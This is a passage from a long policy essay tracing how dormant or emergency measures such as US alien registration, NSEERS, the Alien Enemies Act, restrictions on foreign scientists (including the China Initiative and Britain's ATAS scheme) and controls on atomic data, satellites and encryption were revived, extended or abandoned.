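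In 1952 Congress moved the duties, with some changes, into the Immigration and Nationality Act, which is still the main American immigration statute. The Department of Homeland Security's rule *Alien Registration Form and Evidence of Registration* (2026) sets out the current duties. Anyone who wilfully fails to register faces a fine of up to $5,000, six months in prison or both. Registered foreigners aged 18 or over must carry proof at all times, and all must report a change of address within ten days.

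After the 1940s, the government stopped running a separate register for most people and treated ordinary immigration papers, such as an arrival record or a green card application, as registration. This worked for people who entered legally, but DHS acknowledges that those who crossed the border unseen had no designated form to file. They were therefore legally required to register but had no practical way to do it.

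The law never became completely dormant, although a lawyer challenging its revival told an appeals court that the government had not enforced the requirement for nearly 80 years, according to States Newsroom's *Judges hear case on requiring immigrants without legal status to register* (2025). Until 1981 foreigners also had to report their addresses every January, and millions did. Visa holders kept registering through their visa applications, often without knowing it. Prosecutions of people who failed to register faded, as did efforts to reach those in the country illegally.

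Officials paid little attention to the register, as the regulations show. Until June 2026 the list of registration forms included one for Hungarian refugees under a 1958 law. The list also covered people whose claim to have arrived before July 1924 could not be verified. Anyone who had arrived that early would have been at least 101 years old by June 2026.

### The revival of 2025

President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security to enforce the registration law on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A month later its secretary, Kristi Noem, said that it would help "to track illegal aliens and compel them to leave the country voluntarily", as quoted in the Center for Immigration Studies' *D.C. Circuit Won’t Block Trump Alien Registration Requirements*. The duty to register had barely changed since 1940, when the main fear was of enemy agents, but the government was now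 using it for deportation.

The interim final rule took effect on 11 April 2025. It created an online registration form. After submitting it, most people had to attend an appointment to give fingerprints before they could print proof of registration. According to Courthouse News, the department estimated that the rule covered 2.2 million to 3.2 million people.

Under this rule, someone who is in the country illegally must either give the immigration authorities an address and fingerprints or commit a crime by not registering. The form also asks about crimes the person has committed, even if the police never learned of them. At the appeal hearing in December 2025, Judge Patricia Millett said that this came close to violating the constitutional protection against self-incrimination.

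The immigrant groups that sued argued that the department should have taken public comments before it issued the rule. They did not dispute the 1940 duty itself. The department replied that the rule was procedural because it only supplied a new form for an old obligation. Reviving a dormant law therefore has a large advantage over passing a new one, because a measure that affects millions of people can take effect as a procedural change.

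The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Coalition for Humane Immigrant Rights v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* traces the case. On 10 April 2025, the day before the rule took effect, Judge Trevor McFadden refused to block it because he thought the groups had no standing to sue. In June he acknowledged that this was a mistake but refused again because they had not shown irreparable harm. The appeals court also declined to suspend the rule in August. States Newsroom reports that at the December hearing its judges seemed to doubt that the government was wrong to rely on the old statute, though they were troubled by the form's questions and by its being available only in English. As of early July 2026, the trial court's docket showed no decision on the appeal.

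By then the department had made the rule permanent. The final version took effect on 29 June 2026, after the main comment period drew 4,198 comments, most of them opposed. The department's answers to those comments may weaken the challenge, but they came more than a year after it began applying the rule.

Enforcement has been uneven. Ryan General (2026) found in court records that prosecutors in Alabama charged at least 27 people in 2025 with failing to register (*ICE uses Japanese American internment era law to prosecute immigrants in Alabama*). Many of the cases began with the type of citation officers issue for minor offences on federal land, often with a fine of $200 or less. Immigration lawyers told General that anyone who pays the fine admits guilt and gets a criminal record. Some defendants missed their hearings because the government was holding them in another state.

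The register may also grow. DHS has asked for comments on a plan to stop accepting work permits as proof of registration, because some permit holders have never given fingerprints or the information the statute requires. New permit holders who had not registered another way would then have to. DHS also proposes to add forms, including the asylum application, and to apply a "uniform baseline" of screening to everyone who registers. It says it could add the forms without taking comments first.

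### The register after September 2001

The National Security Entry-Exit Registration System (NSEERS) began at American borders on the first anniversary of the September 11 attacks. Some of the hijackers had broken the terms of their visas, and the Justice Department wanted to check that visitors from certain countries were doing what they had said they would. In November 2002 the department extended the system to men and boys aged 16 or over who were already in the country on temporary visas. The first notice covered citizens of Iran, Iraq, Libya, Sudan and Syria. By January 2003 the list had 25 countries, all of them in the Middle East, Africa or Muslim Asia except North Korea.

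The men had to report to an immigration office, where officers photographed and fingerprinted them, questioned them under oath and checked their names against government databases. They had to come back every year and could leave the country only through designated ports and airports. About 83,000 registered inside the country, and the government put more than 13,000 of them into removal proceedings, mostly over their immigration status. In December 2002, officers in the Los Angeles area arrested several hundred men, many of them Iranian, who had come in to register.

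Officials defended the programme as a way to catch people who overstayed their visas, match fingerprints against those of wanted criminals and discourage terrorists from coming. In 2003 they said 11 registrants had links to terrorism, but gave too little detail for anyone to check. Critics say the programme led to no terrorism convictions. James Ziglar, who ran the immigration service when registration began, later said he knew of no terrorist it had identified.

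The lack of convictions does not prove that the system was useless, because it might have kept some attackers out of the country. This defence is stronger for the border checks, which travellers could not avoid, than for the registration of people already in the country. Domestic registration relied on people coming forward, so it tended to find those who were willing to comply. An attacker could stay at home, and an honest student with a minor visa problem had good reason to do the same.

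Unlike the older laws, NSEERS required a great deal of work from officials, who began to cut it back early. The Department of Homeland Security, which had taken over the program, dropped the automatic yearly interviews in December 2003. From January 2004 a new system took fingerprints and photographs at the border, and it soon covered most foreign visitors, whatever their religion or country. In April 2011 the department removed all 25 countries from the NSEERS list because its automated systems already collected the same information.

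The regulation stayed in place with an empty list, which a future secretary could have refilled by publishing a notice. In November 2016 a news photograph showed Kris Kobach, who had helped design NSEERS, going into a meeting with President-elect Trump carrying a plan to reinstate the program. The next month the department deleted the regulation, which it had left alone for more than five years until someone seemed likely to use it.

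### The Alien Enemies Act

In the summer of 1798, when the United States expected a war with France, Congress passed two laws on the removal of foreigners. The Alien Friends Act let the president deport any foreigner he considered dangerous, even in peacetime. It had a two-year sunset clause and expired in 1800. The Alien Enemies Act had no end date. Opponents objected far less to it because it applied in narrower circumstances, so the sunset clause was not the only reason that one law expired and the other did not.

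The surviving act applies in a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government carries out, attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion", according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *W.M.M. v. Trump*. The president may then detain and remove citizens of the hostile country who are not naturalised Americans. Before 2025, presidents had used the act only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars, according to WBHM's *Trump cannot use Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelan gang members*.

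Under the Alien Enemies Act, British subjects had to report to federal marshals in 1812. In the First World War male German citizens had to register, and Congress extended the act to women in 1918. During the Second World War the government interned about 31,000 people under the act, mainly Japanese, German and Italian citizens and their families. A separate executive order authorized the much larger removal of Japanese Americans, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast.

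The wartime power also lasted beyond the fighting. In 1948, three years after Germany's surrender, the Supreme Court let the government deport a German man because the state of war had not formally ended, and it did not end until October 1951.

On 14 March 2025, President Trump applied the act to members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. His proclamation described the gang's activities as an invasion directed by the Venezuelan government. It covered Venezuelan citizens aged 14 or over who belonged to the gang and were neither naturalised nor permanent residents. The next day the government flew more than 200 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador, 137 of them under the act, although a judge had ordered the planes to turn around.

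The Supreme Court ruled on 7 April that detainees must receive notice and a real chance to challenge their removal in the district where they were held. Twelve days later it stopped the removal of a group in Texas. In September 2025 a panel of the federal appeals court for that region ruled 2–1 that there had been no invasion or predatory incursion. The panel thought the government's own facts did not meet the act's conditions (Kudrin and Thomas, 2025, *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals*). Within a month the full court threw out that ruling and agreed to rehear the case.

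On 13 August 2026, the court dismissed the appeal in *W.M.M. v. Trump* as moot without deciding the main question, because the government had removed all three named detainees under ordinary immigration law. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote that an order against removal under the 1798 act could no longer help them. Judge James Ho agreed that the case was moot but would have upheld the proclamation.

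In *The End of the Alien Enemies*, the law professor Steve Vladeck calls the litigation a practical defeat for the government, because there is no sign that it has removed anyone under the act since 15 March 2025. He adds that no binding precedent prevents this president or a later one from trying again. The Supreme Court's order in the Texas case was to last only until the appeal and any further petition were over.

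The 137 men have done better on procedure, though their gains so far are limited. In December 2025, a judge ruled that the government had denied them due process. In February 2026, he ordered it to help those who had reached third countries to return and argue their cases, according to CBS News' *Judge orders Trump administration to facilitate return of some Venezuelan migrants*. The government appealed, and judges had heard the arguments by late September. Law360's *DC Circ. Judges Clash Over Fate Of Deported Venezuelans* describes two of them as divided.

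### Time in law and time in use

| Measure | Time in law | Time enforced | Change in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| British aliens powers | 58 years as emergency powers, then police registration until 2022 | Throughout | From enemy citizens to foreigners in general, then about 40 countries |
| US Alien Registration Act | 86 years so far | General registration in the 1940s, yearly address reports until 1981, revived in 2025 | Same basic duty, now aimed at people in the country illegally |
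| NSEERS | 14 years | About eight and a half years, with fewer interviews after 2003 | From 5 countries to 25 in a few months, then none |
| Alien Enemies Act | 228 years so far | Three wars and their aftermath, then removals on one day in March 2025 | From men to women in 1918, and from wartime enemies to alleged gang members in 2025 |

Only the two measures with the longest gaps in enforcement are still in force. This fits the earlier prediction that dormant powers last because they require no work from officials. NSEERS needed interview rooms, staff and yearly appointments, which gave the agency running it reasons to stop. Britain's register took work too, but the police did much of it, and the Home Office relied on the same powers for the rest of its immigration controls.

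In each case the government either extended the measure to more people or used it against a different target. The British and NSEERS extensions came while officials were actively using the powers. The US government applied the statutes of 1798 and 1940 to new targets after long periods of little use, when few people were paying attention to them.

### What a dormant register leaves behind

An American federal law does not expire just because nobody enforces it. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1953, when it let prosecutors in Washington use an 1873 law, which officials had ignored for about 75 years, against a restaurant that refused to serve Black customers. Reviving an old law can also help the people it was meant to protect, as it did in that case.

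Deleting a regulation leaves the statute that authorized it in place. One section of the 1952 act lets the government write special registration rules for particular classes of foreigners, including any class without permanent residence. NSEERS relied on it, and DHS cited it again in 2026 as a backup authority for the new rule. The government could probably use the same section to register foreign AI researchers on temporary visas, without new legislation.

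What happens to the records depends on a country's filing habits as much as on its laws. The 1940 registration gave each person an alien registration number, and the immigration service still identifies people by numbers in that series. Family historians can order copies of the original forms. In Britain, the authorities destroyed most of the police records, and only about a thousand of the many thousands of files on foreigners in London survive. The NSEERS records continued to affect people after the system stopped. In 2012 the department said it would excuse men who had missed registration for good reason, but a man who had wilfully failed to register could still lose a green card for it.

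Officials can also copy procedures from old registers. Under NSEERS, the government tested fingerprinting visitors at the border, which it then extended to nearly all visitors. The 2025 revival used online accounts and fingerprint offices that the immigration service already ran for other purposes. By May 2026 it had cost foreigners an estimated $21.3 million, mostly in time and travel, while the department put its own cost of taking and processing the fingerprints at $0.6 million. The new register burdens officials much less than NSEERS did, so they have less reason to give it up.

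## What became of earlier restrictions on foreign or suspect scientists?

American restrictions on suspect scientists have usually ended sooner for citizens than for foreigners. By 1964 the Supreme Court had stopped the government from denying passports to communists, but a similar ban on visits by foreign communists lasted until 1990. The China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign that led to charges against about two dozen academics, ended after little more than three years, but a ban on some Chinese graduate students, imposed in the same period, is still in force.

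### After Klaus Fuchs

In January 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, confessed to passing atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. He had worked with the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. A law already restricted atomic information, and Congress now added restrictions on people. In September, three months into the Korean War, it passed the Internal Security Act, better known as the McCarran Act, over President Truman's veto. The act barred foreigners who were or had been members of a communist party from entering the United States. An immigration law of 1952 kept this ban.

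In 1951 the State Department refused a visa to Ernst Chain, who had shared a Nobel Prize for penicillin, and in 1954 it refused one to the physicist Paul Dirac. Other applicants heard nothing until their conference was over. In October 1952 the physicist Victor Weisskopf estimated in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that at least half of the foreign scientists who wanted to visit ran into some difficulty.

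The government controlled American scientists through passports and security clearances. It refused the chemist Linus Pauling a passport in 1952, and in 1954 it withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Officials also checked the loyalty of about five million federal employees between 1947 and 1956. By a common estimate, about 2,700 were fired and 12,000 resigned, though most were not scientists.

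Probably none of these measures would have caught Fuchs. He arrived during the war as an approved member of an ally's team, and codebreakers exposed him by reading old Soviet cables. Two other spies at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were born in New York. The measures may have deterred later spies, but nobody can count how many.

The harm from such restrictions is easier to see in the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. He lost his clearance in 1950 and decided to return to China. The US government ordered his deportation as an alleged communist but also stopped him from leaving, because of what he knew. He finally left in 1955 and went on to lead China's missile programme.

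The controls on citizens ended first. In 1956 the Supreme Court limited summary dismissals on security grounds to sensitive jobs. Two years later it ruled that Congress had not authorized the State Department to deny passports over political beliefs, and in 1964 it struck down the McCarran Act's own passport ban. Foreigners did worse in court. In 1972 the justices upheld the refusal of a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist economist whom American professors had invited to speak. Congress encouraged waivers from 1977, and in 1990 it repealed most of the bar on temporary visitors. Communist party membership can still keep a foreigner from getting a green card.

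The passport and visa rules come close to the fair test of the blame mechanism described earlier. Both responded to the same fear in the same years, but the passport rules restricted citizens and the visa rules restricted foreigners. The rule for foreigners lasted about 26 years longer. Much of that difference came from the courts, which protected a citizen's right to travel but left visas to the government.

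### The weapons laboratories in 1999

In May 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear warheads. Intelligence agencies had concluded a month earlier that Chinese spies had obtained some classified weapons information. They could not determine how much that information had helped China, which also drew on published work, conferences and its own research. Controls at the laboratories had been lax. In 1997 congressional auditors found that two of the three weapons laboratories had run background checks on only about 5% of visitors from countries the Energy Department considered sensitive.

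Suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen who worked at Los Alamos. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons data, though not with espionage, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, the government dropped the other 58, and the judge apologised to him. Lee had committed a real security breach by copying restricted files onto tapes. But in response to the case, academic groups urged Asian Americans not to apply for jobs at the laboratories, which rely heavily on physicists.

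Congress responded to the scare in October 1999 with a temporary ban on laboratory visitors from sensitive countries, including China, Russia and India. The ban could end once the energy secretary certified that the laboratories had proper safeguards. The same law required a background review for each such visitor, and that requirement had no end date.

The review is still law, and Congress has since added a stricter rule. Since April 2025, citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have needed a special waiver to enter the non-public parts of the weapons laboratories. In January 2025 the Energy Department also added South Korea, an ally, to its list of sensitive countries.

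Staff fared better than visitors. After 1999 the department planned lie-detector tests for thousands of laboratory employees, most of them citizens. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, reported in 2002 that the tests were too inaccurate for mass screening, and the department cut them back in 2006.

### Visas Mantis

Visas Mantis is a security review for visa applicants in fields with military uses, meant to keep them from taking sensitive technology home. The State Department set it up in 1998, but consuls referred far more applicants after the attacks of September 2001. Scientists soon complained of missed terms and conferences. In a random sample of checks on science students and scholars from April to June 2003, GAO found that the checks took 67 days on average.

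GAO's *Border Security* (2005) reported that the average wait for a clearance was about 15 days by November 2004. About 71% of the requests came from American posts in China, Russia and Ukraine, according to Government Executive's *Student visitor screening process improvements cut clearance time* (2005). The government had added staff, given consuls clearer guidance and replaced its old methods with electronic tracking, according to the American Institute of Physics' science policy service. It also made clearances valid for four years for students and two for exchange visitors, up from one year. The longer validity probably mattered to doctoral students as much as the shorter wait, because under the old rule someone who went home every summer could need a new check each time.

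The government kept the power to check any applicant through all these changes. The review had become less burdensome for universities and applicants, so they had less reason to fight it, and consuls still use it today. The burden can also rise again, as it did in June 2018, when the State Department began limiting some Chinese graduate students in robotics, aviation and advanced manufacturing to one-year visas instead of the usual five-year ones.

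### What the China Initiative caught

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 against economic espionage for China. Officials had good reason to worry. According to *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022), the department said that about 60% of all trade secret theft cases had some connection to China. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation. Another jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme.

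Recruitment attempts have continued. In June 2026 American authorities shut down websites posing as consulting companies. Prosecutors said the sites had used offers of paid research to reach people with national security expertise (DiMolfetta, 2026, *DOJ shutters alleged China-linked operation targeting current and former feds*).

The initiative's overall results were poor, however. It produced more than 70 cases, about 90% of them involving ethnically Chinese people, and only about a quarter ended in convictions, usually on much lesser charges, according to Alabama Public Radio (2024). The conviction rate understates what prosecutors achieved, because some defendants were in China and never came to trial, but this does not explain the poor results against professors. Investigators looked into about 150 academics and charged some two dozen, according to *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022). A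 judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022.

Most of the academic cases concerned undisclosed ties to China rather than theft. Universities and funding agencies have a legitimate interest in knowing about a second employer, but a false answer on a grant form is weak evidence of spying. Thorp (2022), the editor of the *Science* journals, argued in the editorial *The China Initiative must end* that investigators had found very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China early.

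In a separate campaign starting in 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked universities to investigate scientists who had not declared foreign support. By July 2021 these inquiries had covered at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases involved China. Some of the scientists lost their grants or jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation. According to *Pandora's Box*, the agency's director later acknowledged that government actions had created a difficult climate for Asian researchers.

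### Closed, and partly continued

The Justice Department ended the China Initiative on 23 February 2022 after complaints of ethnic bias. The department replaced it with a broader strategy against threats from foreign states, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. The FBI later said it still had more than 2,000 cases related to China. The initiative's name and most of the prosecutions of professors over disclosure had ended, but investigations of theft continued under ordinary criminal law.

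Members of the House have tried several times to revive the China Initiative. A critic told AIP that one bill, which passed the House but did not become law, would have re-established it "in all but name". In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 for a spending package with instructions to revive the programme's policies. The instructions, as quoted by Chu and Hirono, two Democratic members of Congress who opposed them, included a new office to counter Chinese espionage in business, research institutions and academia. Congress removed the language in January 2026, after 82 civil rights and other groups objected, according to NextShark's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*.

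Some lawyers think the government has revived the China Initiative. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, said in June 2026 that the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0", although most investigations had not led to charges. NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* also quotes a California lawyer who sees a shift from criminal prosecution to less visible civil enforcement.

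The people charged have changed too. United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper summarising reports in *Science* and the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, described four Chinese postdoctoral researchers who were convicted and expelled from the United States. Their cases concerned customs rules for biological materials rather than hidden ties to China. Officers accused Youhuang Xiang of Indiana University of smuggling *E. coli* samples and concealing his Communist Party membership. He spent four months in detention, pleaded guilty and left under a deportation order. In another case, prosecutors called a wheat fungus a potential weapon of agricultural terrorism, while plant scientists said the strain was already widespread in the United States.

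The convictions show that some researchers broke import rules, which exist for good reasons, but they provide little evidence about espionage. A postdoctoral researcher on a temporary visa is also far less able to fight charges than Chen, an American citizen with tenure whose university paid for his defence.

### What the scrutiny did to research

For *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. About 72% did not feel safe as researchers. According to a summary by Stanford's China centre, SCCEI, 61% had considered leaving the country and 45% were avoiding federal grant applications.

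The survey is better evidence that fear was common than of how common it was. Its percentages are probably too high for Chinese American scientists as a whole, because the sample was not random and frightened people had more reason to answer. Respondents who wanted the initiative to end also had a motive to exaggerate.

Xie and colleagues also tracked the addresses scientists listed on their papers. Departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the initiative began, and two thirds of those who left went to China. But departures had already been rising for years, and the pandemic and better jobs in China may account for part of the increase.

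In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) compared two groups of life scientists at American institutions: 35,140 lead researchers who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. Their method, difference-in-differences, measures how much the gap between two groups changes after an event, so lasting differences between the groups don't affect the result. Relative to the second group, the first group's publications in medicine and the life sciences fell by 2.1% after 2018, and citations to them fell by about 10%.

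The decline started in 2019, before Covid. Twelve scientists told the team about lost funding, fewer students from China and reluctance to start projects with Chinese partners. Citations are an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a scientist who drops a Chinese co-author also loses some of the readers that co-author brought. The papers may not have been 10% less useful.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, matched 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had worked with other foreigners. From 2019, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 8% of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the second.

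Many scientists changed topics, and those who did lost less funding on average. Changing topics did not protect scientists of Asian descent, people early in their careers or those in the most sensitive fields. The funding figure doesn't show whether agencies rejected these scientists more often or they applied less often. Many of Xie's respondents said they avoided federal grants, so much of the loss may come from scientists who never applied.

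Both studies measure the combined effect of everything that changed for scientists with Chinese partners after 2018, including the NIH inquiries, visa rules and pressure from Beijing, so they cannot isolate the effect of the China Initiative. A security official could also accept every figure and reply that less collaboration was partly the aim. That position is reasonable for research on jet engines but harder to defend in the life sciences, where most of the work was going to be published anyway.

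### The ban on some Chinese graduate students

On 29 May 2020 President Trump issued Proclamation 10043, which bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from the United States if they have past or present ties to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion strategy", its policy of using civilian research for the armed forces. Having studied at one can be enough. The Express Tribune reported that the government presented the proclamation as part of its response to China's curbs on democracy in Hong Kong, so the crisis had little to do with the danger the rule addressed.

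By 8 September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the rule, and it called the people affected a small subset of Chinese students. *Students hit out at US visa refusals* (Zhu, 2021), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported that researchers at Georgetown University estimated the rule could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, about a fifth of new Chinese enrolments in American graduate programmes in science and engineering. The estimate depends on which universities officials count, and neither figure includes students who never applied.

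The proclamation has no expiry date. President Biden left it in place for his whole term, although his Justice Department closed the China Initiative. In January 2026, Binghamton University still listed the proclamation's terms for foreign students. The university explains that the rule does not itself cancel the visas of students already in the country, but that they may be unable to return if they leave, so a student can go five years without seeing home while finishing a doctorate.

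### Britain's approval scheme

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) began in November 2007, replacing a voluntary arrangement under which universities had referred applicants who concerned them to the government. Foreign postgraduates in certain subjects must get a certificate before they apply for a visa, so that officials can check for links to weapons of mass destruction. ATAS was introduced more slowly and deliberately than the American measures, but it has grown more than any of them.

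In 2020 the foreign ministry added advanced conventional military technology to the scheme, and in 2021 it extended the checks from students to researchers. Refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to 128 in 2020, 951 in 2021 and 1,104 in 2022, according to Technology Times' *Scientists students entry to UK refused amid China crackdown* (2023). Some of those refused already worked in Britain, including five Chinese scientists at Imperial College London.

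The latest figures are in the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). Officials approved 28,370 applications in 2025 and refused 1,343, or 4.5% of those decided. They refused about 7% of researchers and 4% of students. In 2022, they refused 2.2% of roughly 50,000 applicants. If the figures are comparable, the refusal rate has roughly doubled while the number of applicants has fallen.

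According to a written answer on Parallel Parliament, officials do not publish the scheme's refusals by nationality because they consider it "country-agnostic". But citizens of the United States, Japan, the European Economic Area and several other allies don't need a certificate. Without figures by country, outsiders can't tell how much of the rise is due to Chinese applicants, stricter officials or the wider list of subjects.

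The government's main argument for the checks is that nobody can take knowledge back once it is shared. Seema Malhotra, a Foreign Office minister, made this argument in a Commons debate in January 2026 and said that officials decide about 98% of applications within 30 working days (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Liberal Democrat MP Wendy Chamberlain described delays of up to six months and companies that had given up on university projects while waiting. When her office rang the ministry's helpline, the person who answered did not know what the scheme was. She still called the checks "incredibly important" and asked for them to be faster.

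### Why some shrank and others grew

Chamberlain's position is typical of the institutions that foreign scientists depend on. Universities mainly want their students to arrive on time, so they pressed for shorter waits under Visas Mantis and got them. They have less reason to lobby for the few per cent whom officials refuse, since another applicant will usually take the place.

The China Initiative provoked a different kind of opposition because it threatened people already in the United States. Its defendants had colleagues and lawyers, and prosecutors had to prove their case in public. The weakness of the evidence against Hu and Chen therefore became public too. A consul who wrongly refuses a visa to a student in Wuhan never has to present the evidence, and since the Mandel case American courts seldom ask for it.

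The level of danger also matters, as Posner and Vermeule would predict. Congress repealed most of the bar on communist visitors as the Cold War was ending, and the laboratory rules tightened again as rivalry with China grew. A change in danger explains less well why the Biden administration ended the prosecution program against Chinese espionage in 2022 but kept the visa proclamation. Biden's predecessor had introduced both within two years. The proclamation may have survived partly because visa rules are more precise than prosecutions, although it can exclude people for where they studied, regardless of what they worked on there.

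## What became of earlier emergency controls on technology?

The United States has kept atomic information secret by law for 80 years. It treated commercial satellites as munitions for about 15 years, and in 2000 it lifted most of its Cold War controls on encryption. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 formally lasted 22 months, but officials never enforced its main requirements. In all four cases the government eventually relaxed the rules for friendly countries but kept or tightened controls on rivals, so whether a control has ended often depends on the customer's country.

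### Atomic information

In December 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act. His first version encouraged scientists to share most of what they knew. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. A month later the British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic project in Canada. The Senate committee replaced the bill's section on sharing information with one on controlling it, and President Truman signed the act on 1 August 1946.

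The act created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material in them, and using that material to generate power, unless officials released it. Restricted data is "born secret", meaning it is secret from its creation, whereas ordinary military information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. On the government's reading of the act, a private citizen who works out a bomb design from library books may not publish it.

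Congress later removed the parts of the law that caused the most trouble. The 1946 act stopped Americans from sharing weapons information with Britain, even though British scientists had helped build the first bombs, and Britain tested its own in 1952. A new act in 1954 gave companies access to the information they needed to build power stations, and an amendment in 1958 allowed close cooperation with Britain again. After that, few businesses or allied governments had a strong reason to fight the rule.

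The courts have never settled whether the rule is constitutional. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author had pieced the article together from interviews and public sources. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled.

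Officials still enforce the law. In 2022 a judge sentenced Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy engineer, to more than 19 years in prison for trying to sell restricted data on submarine reactors. The amount of secret information has fallen at times as well as risen. In 1993 the Energy Department disclosed 204 previously secret nuclear tests. Five years later, Congress worried that the department was releasing too much and ordered new checks of old files for restricted data.

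It is hard to tell what this secrecy has prevented. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but Klaus Fuchs had given it the most useful secrets before the act took effect. Secrecy may have slowed smaller countries and terrorist groups more, because they had no spies at Los Alamos.

### Satellites as munitions

In the 1990s American companies often launched their satellites on Chinese rockets, which were cheap but unreliable. One exploded in January 1995 while carrying a satellite made by Hughes. In February 1996 another crashed into a hillside near the launch site, destroying a satellite made by Space Systems/Loral and killing people in a nearby village. Engineers from the two companies helped work out what had gone wrong. Advice that makes a satellite launcher more reliable can also improve a missile, and the government later said the engineers had needed State Department licences, which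 they did not have.

The government had meanwhile been loosening its controls. It had moved some commercial communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient one in 1992, and most of the rest in 1996. In April 1998 newspapers reported the companies' work on the failed launches and the large political donations of Loral's chairman. The House set up the Cox committee that June. A defence act that President Clinton signed in October 1998 returned all the satellites and their parts to the munitions list from 15 March 1999. The committee did not publish its report until May 1999. Loral later settled for $20 million and Hughes for $32 million.

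The new rule covered far more than Chinese launches. A company now needed a munitions licence to send a satellite part to France or discuss a design with a Canadian customer. Because Congress had put satellites on the munitions list by statute, no president could remove them. The House voted in 2009 to give the president that power, but the Senate did not act. In 2012 the Defense and State departments reported that most communications satellites could leave the list without harming national security. Congress restored the president's authority in the defence act of January 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control during 2014. The 2013 act kept the ban on sending them to China or launching them there.

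The American satellite industry argued that it had lost much of its market because of the US munitions rules. By its trade association's count, American companies earned about 63% of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue in the late 1990s and about 42% in the following decade. European manufacturers advertised satellites containing no parts covered by the rules, and sold some of them to Chinese operators.

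The fall in market share is weak evidence of how much damage the rules did. Demand for satellites collapsed after the telecommunications crash of 2000–01, European manufacturers were improving anyway, and a few large orders can shift a year's market shares. In a 2007 government survey, American space companies blamed the rules for about $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, or nearly $600 million a year. That figure is more direct evidence because it concerns particular sales, but the companies estimated it themselves and wanted the rules changed. The rules probably caused some of the fall in market share, but not all of it.

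### Encryption and the Bernstein case

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War, the State Department treated encryption products as munitions because the National Security Agency wanted to keep reading other countries' messages. No single incident led to these controls.

In the early 1990s American companies could easily export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number an attacker may have to try. In 1995 a French researcher used spare computers to break a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days. Netscape's American customers could get 128-bit keys, which would have taken him 2^88 times as long to break.

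Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech, because people use it to express ideas, even though a computer can also run it. In December she ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because it let officials block publication without the safeguards that the First Amendment requires.

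In November 1996, President Clinton moved control of most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, but restrictions remained. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys only if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. The 56-bit limit was soon out of date. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Bernstein, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

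The Commerce rules also exempted printed books. Supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, made the rule look absurd by printing the program's source code in books, legally shipping them to Europe and scanning the pages back into computers.

Bernstein won again in May 1999, when an appeals court panel upheld Patel's decision 2–1, but his case did not produce a lasting precedent. The full court withdrew the panel's opinion so that it could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules violated the amendment.

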